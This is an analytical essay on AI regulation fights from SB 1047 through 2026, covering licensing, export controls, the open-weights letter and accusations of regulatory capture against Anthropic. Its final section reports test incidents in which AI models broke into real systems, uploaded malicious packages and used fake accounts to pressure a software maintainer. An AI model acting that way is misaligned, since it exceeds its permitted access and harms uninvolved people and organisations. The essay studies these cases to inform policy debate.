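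Meta's opposition is less telling, because the company publishes the weights of its Llama models and had an interest in protecting that practice. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also objected, warning Wiener of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

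Anthropic's letters are mixed evidence. Most of its requests would have made the law less demanding for every covered developer. It also wanted the state to have the power to raise the thresholds, which would have exempted more companies. But it asked for the law to be built around safety plans like the one it already had, and complained that some companies had not adopted any. That fits the former congressional staffer's suspicion that large companies want the law to require what they already do. The most awkward case is the pricing rule, which the bill's campaign had presented as a protection for competition. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, got the rule removed. Its stated reason, correctly, was that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes, but the change also spared Anthropic a constraint on its own prices.

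The bill's likely effect on competition is separate from these motives. Few companies could spend $100 million on training, so the threshold spared small developers almost entirely, but it did not protect them as users of other companies' models. Yuriy Dybskiy, a start-up founder who asked Newsom to veto the bill, said that small firms like his could compete with large ones only by building on open models. If liability discouraged Meta from releasing its next model, such a firm would suffer even though the bill placed no duty on it.

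Ball argued that the August amendments left this problem in place. Developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's modifications did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He feared that courts would in practice hold open developers liable whatever precautions they took. He also credited liability waivers with much of the success of open-source software. The final bill voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, so an open developer could not have relied on the usual disclaimer.

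Supporters replied that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, made this point to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, noting that the common law has no exception for harm computers cause. The final bill also excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. These limits make Ball's prediction look too pessimistic, but open models would still have been at a disadvantage, because their developers would have had to take nearly all of their care before release. If the law had discouraged open releases, it would have helped closed labs such as OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which tried to loosen it.

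### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In September Jeffries signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, as president of Kentauros AI. Its 228 listed signatories said the bill would stifle open-source development and hurt small businesses. In his own message Jeffries called it "innovation crushing" and warned that California was about to repeat Europe's mistakes. He did not mention Anthropic, whose first letter came two months after his post on X, or repeat his claims about a kill switch or permanent liability. Another signatory, Shivani Mitra of the start-up Nous Research, called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by "powerful monopolies", although OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

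Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* reports that he objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. The bill would have exempted a small model used in a dangerous setting but applied in full to a large one doing harmless work. Newsom's objection was close to Jeffries's preference for separate rules for separate industries. Newsom did not reject regulation altogether. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, he convened a group of experts the same month to advise California on frontier models.

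## OpenAI and Anthropic on licensing, export controls and open weights, 2025 to 2026

Jeffries argued against licensing in 2023 and 2024, when American companies could release a model without asking permission. By June 2026 the White House was deciding model by model what OpenAI and Anthropic could offer and to whom. In the meantime, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, had named Anthropic in an accusation similar to Jeffries's.

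### Altman's changes of position

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he changed direction again and backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown in AI development, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Altman's change of mind on licensing in 2025 counts against a fixed plan to use it to keep competitors out, because the threat from open models was greater then than in 2023. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that competed with OpenAI's best. The change is still compatible with ordinary self-interest, since an American licence would have bound OpenAI and done little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights abroad. Altman may also have been responding to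 politics, since the Trump administration, unlike the senators of 2023, was not looking for a regulator.

### SB 53 and Sacks's accusation

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047. They don't need permission to train or release a model, and they aren't responsible under the law for copies that other people have modified.

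Two weeks after Newsom signed it, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. As Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explained it, Anthropic supposedly uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. (The DMV is the office that issues driving licences in many American states.)

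Jeffries had described much the same mechanism in 2023, but his target was the founder of Inflection AI, and he didn't mention Anthropic. Sacks's version depends more on motive, and some of the evidence that circulated with it was poor. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard secondhand, from people he trusted, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker later thanked another participant in the discussion for "setting the record straight", but maintained that the story was believable because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

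Amodei replied to Baker on X that whether regulation concentrates power depends on what it contains. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. His example was SB 53, which he said "completely" exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that SB 1047 had set a lower limit and that Anthropic had objected.

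Amodei overstated the exemption. Under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a risk plan and can be fined. Still, the law is a poor way to crush a competitor. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold, and most of the work the law requires is writing documents.

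SB 53 does fit the former congressional staffer's suspicion about large companies that want their own practices made law, since Anthropic already had a plan of this kind and its competitors had to do more to comply. Sacks also had a reasonable point about state laws in general, because a small firm with no lawyers would find several states' rules harder to follow than one federal rule. One remedy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. But Amodei complained that in early 2026 most of the industry wanted to override every state's rules without any apparent federal rules to replace them.

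### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that this shut out many of Anthropic's own employees, and that the company had called for a pause in AI development shortly before. The Commerce Department used export controls, which Anna Eshoo had suggested in 2022 against releases like Stable Diffusion. Anthropic objected to the order but withdrew both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards.

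Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 1 July it lifted the remaining restrictions. It had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treated these interventions as licensing in practice, although Congress had passed no licensing law and the administration's executive order disclaimed licensing.

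The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, summarised an account of the episode by Dean Ball, the policy writer who had opposed SB 1047. Ball thought the security problems were real but the process was bad. The White House had no settled rules and would say no by default until it wrote some. The government's testing centre, CAISI, was under a stop-work order for most of the episode, so officials were restricting models while the people best able to test them were idle. Ball argued that developers can find and correct a model's problems only by releasing it widely, with cautious safeguards at first. Jeffries had drawn the same lesson from ChatGPT in 2023.

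The order is a poor example of regulatory capture by Anthropic. Anthropic lost its two best products for more than two weeks, and the administration that took them away included its most prominent accuser. Even if Anthropic wanted regulation and got the wrong kind, it had hardly captured the regulator.

The order better supports Jeffries's worry about effects. When officials choose 100 institutions that may use a model, a start-up that isn't on the list can't build on it, however safe its product. Yet the order hurt closed models and helped open ones, the opposite of what he had predicted licensing would do. Palazzolo reported in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built apps on Fable 5 felt burned and were turning to models that the government could not easily take away. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, saw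 the same shift among businesses and countries. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, he blamed Anthropic as well as the government, because Anthropic had put its own restrictions on the use of Fable 5.

This only partly tests Jeffries's prediction, because the government had restricted particular closed models but no open ones. By August, according to Amodei, the administration was reportedly planning to test open-weight models too as they approached the frontier.

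### Counting the warnings

Some critics blamed Anthropic for the order, saying its warnings had frightened the government into acting. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) described an attempt by the Financial Times to measure those warnings in official statements, social media posts and articles. The newspaper found that in 2026, five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman.

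The gap is large enough to show that the two companies talk about AI differently in public, but it doesn't show why. A company that believed its models were dangerous would use these words often, and so would one that wanted to frighten legislators. The categories are also broad. The word "regulation" appears both in sentences opposing a regulation and in sentences requesting one, and a company disputing restrictions with the government will naturally write about those restrictions.

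Comparing Anthropic's public warnings with its private lobbying would give better evidence of its motive, as would checking whether it warned more loudly when a competitor caught up. If the critics are right that the warnings helped bring about the June order, they lost Anthropic a good deal of business. That makes a purely commercial motive somewhat less likely, though companies do misjudge the effects of their own publicity.

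### The open-weights letter

In July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter began by recalling how open-source software had come to run most of the internet and many military systems, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising the letter and wrote that it eventually had 235 signatories. OpenAI signed shortly after the letter appeared.

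The signatories' case was close to the one Jeffries had made three years earlier. They cited the history of open-source software and warned that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Jeffries had used the Equifax breach to make the same point. The objection that a closed model is still harder to get applies to both arguments.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people took this as proof that it wanted open models banned. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published, he agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers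 more control. But he wanted tests to establish whether a given open model was dangerous. He thought testing would have to be worldwide to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

Amodei's denial is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letters on SB 1047, which did not propose a ban. The effect of his tests on open models would depend on what a model must do to pass and what happens if it fails. If an open model has to remain safe after strangers have fine-tuned it, perhaps no powerful one could pass, and the test would amount to a ban on them. If the developer only has to show that the model adds little to what criminals can already get, most might pass. Amodei pointed to research on training models in modules as one way to make open weights safer, which suggests that he did not expect every open model to fail. A worldwide agreement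 would be hard to get, and without one, American developers might have to withhold models while Chinese developers published theirs.

In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya judged that the security case for restricting weights becomes much stronger once models consistently outdo human experts at breaking into computer systems. It also judged that restrictions at any capability level do little against attackers who can train their own model or steal one. The firm took the charge of self-interest against Anthropic seriously, but called the company's proposal to test by capability and exempt smaller developers "the right structure".

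Anthropic has a commercial interest here. In June it accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, a practice called distillation. If Alibaba trained a model on those answers and published it, Anthropic would have helped create a free competitor. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei had also argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Such limits slow the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

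The letter's backers had interests as well. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and loses sales when the government restricts exports. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models, whoever made them. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since the company, like Anthropic, earns its money mainly from closed models. OpenAI may have had little to lose by signing, because the letter placed no obligation on it.

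### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. A lab that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

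A power to block training falls slightly short of a licensing requirement, because a company could go ahead unless the government stopped it. But it is much closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than to Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company didn't want California to sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Amodei had explained the earlier caution in an essay that June. He wrote that it was difficult to design the right policies while AI's most radical effects were still in the future, so Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures that would keep options open and give a better view of the risks. That is a plausible reason for the change, though Anthropic had also become far richer since 2024 and could more easily afford strict rules.

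Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Amodei had argued in August that slowing only the best models would hurt the frontier labs and help their challengers, including the makers of open models. This is right for challengers that are catching up, but the rule would also make it harder for them to overtake the leaders. Suppose a leading lab and a challenger each need six months to build a new generation of models, and the challenger is six months behind. If only the leader has to wait an extra three months each time, the challenger draws level after two generations. It is then a frontier lab too, and has to wait the same extra three months.

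The challenger would also need enough money and chips to keep up. Amodei thinks that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open weights would only shift some of that power towards whoever owns the most computing hardware.

In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. Ben Rossen, whom thezvi quoted, pointed out that the president could now fire at will the leaders of a hypothetical commission with power to license large training runs. Josh Hawley had feared capture by industry, but after this ruling a president could also use a new agency to reward friendly companies and punish others. That strengthens Jeffries's objection that an organisation that deserves trust today may not deserve it later.

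Ball proposed that elected officials decide what level of safety is acceptable and that private auditors, supervised by the government, do the technical checks. He saw a similar approach in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Amodei supported a related idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. A private body would be harder for a president to control, but AI companies could capture it more easily if they funded it and supplied its experts.

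### Models that attacked real systems

In 2023 Jeffries called fear of AI "just a con job". By the summer of 2026 there had been real incidents. Willison (2026) listed "accidental cyberattacks" by OpenAI and Anthropic models under test among the main subjects of his July newsletter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public site for sharing software. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

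The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and given it internet access. When they replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked no less often. The mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

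Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, also confirmed an intrusion, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). A sceptic could say that Anthropic benefits from stories about how powerful its models are, but that explanation doesn't work for Meta.

The incidents show that current models can enter real systems without permission and that professional testers can fail to contain them. The damage seems to have been limited, and the British institute reported none in its case. The incidents justify better isolation of test machines and prompt reporting of accidents. They are a weaker argument for licensing, because a licence to release a model would not prevent accidents in the tests a developer runs to obtain it. Because Anthropic's models are closed, the incidents also support the open-weights letter's warning that closed models can fail.

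Many arguments about existential risk start from the possibility that a capable system will keep pursuing a task when it has good reason to stop. The British replay is a small, real example of that behaviour. It makes one step of those arguments more credible, but it doesn't show that the later steps would follow or how likely they are. None of these models permanently escaped human control or tried to seize power, and people discovered and investigated what they had done. Nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from a handful of failed tests, so Jeffries's 2023 complaint about invented percentages still holds.
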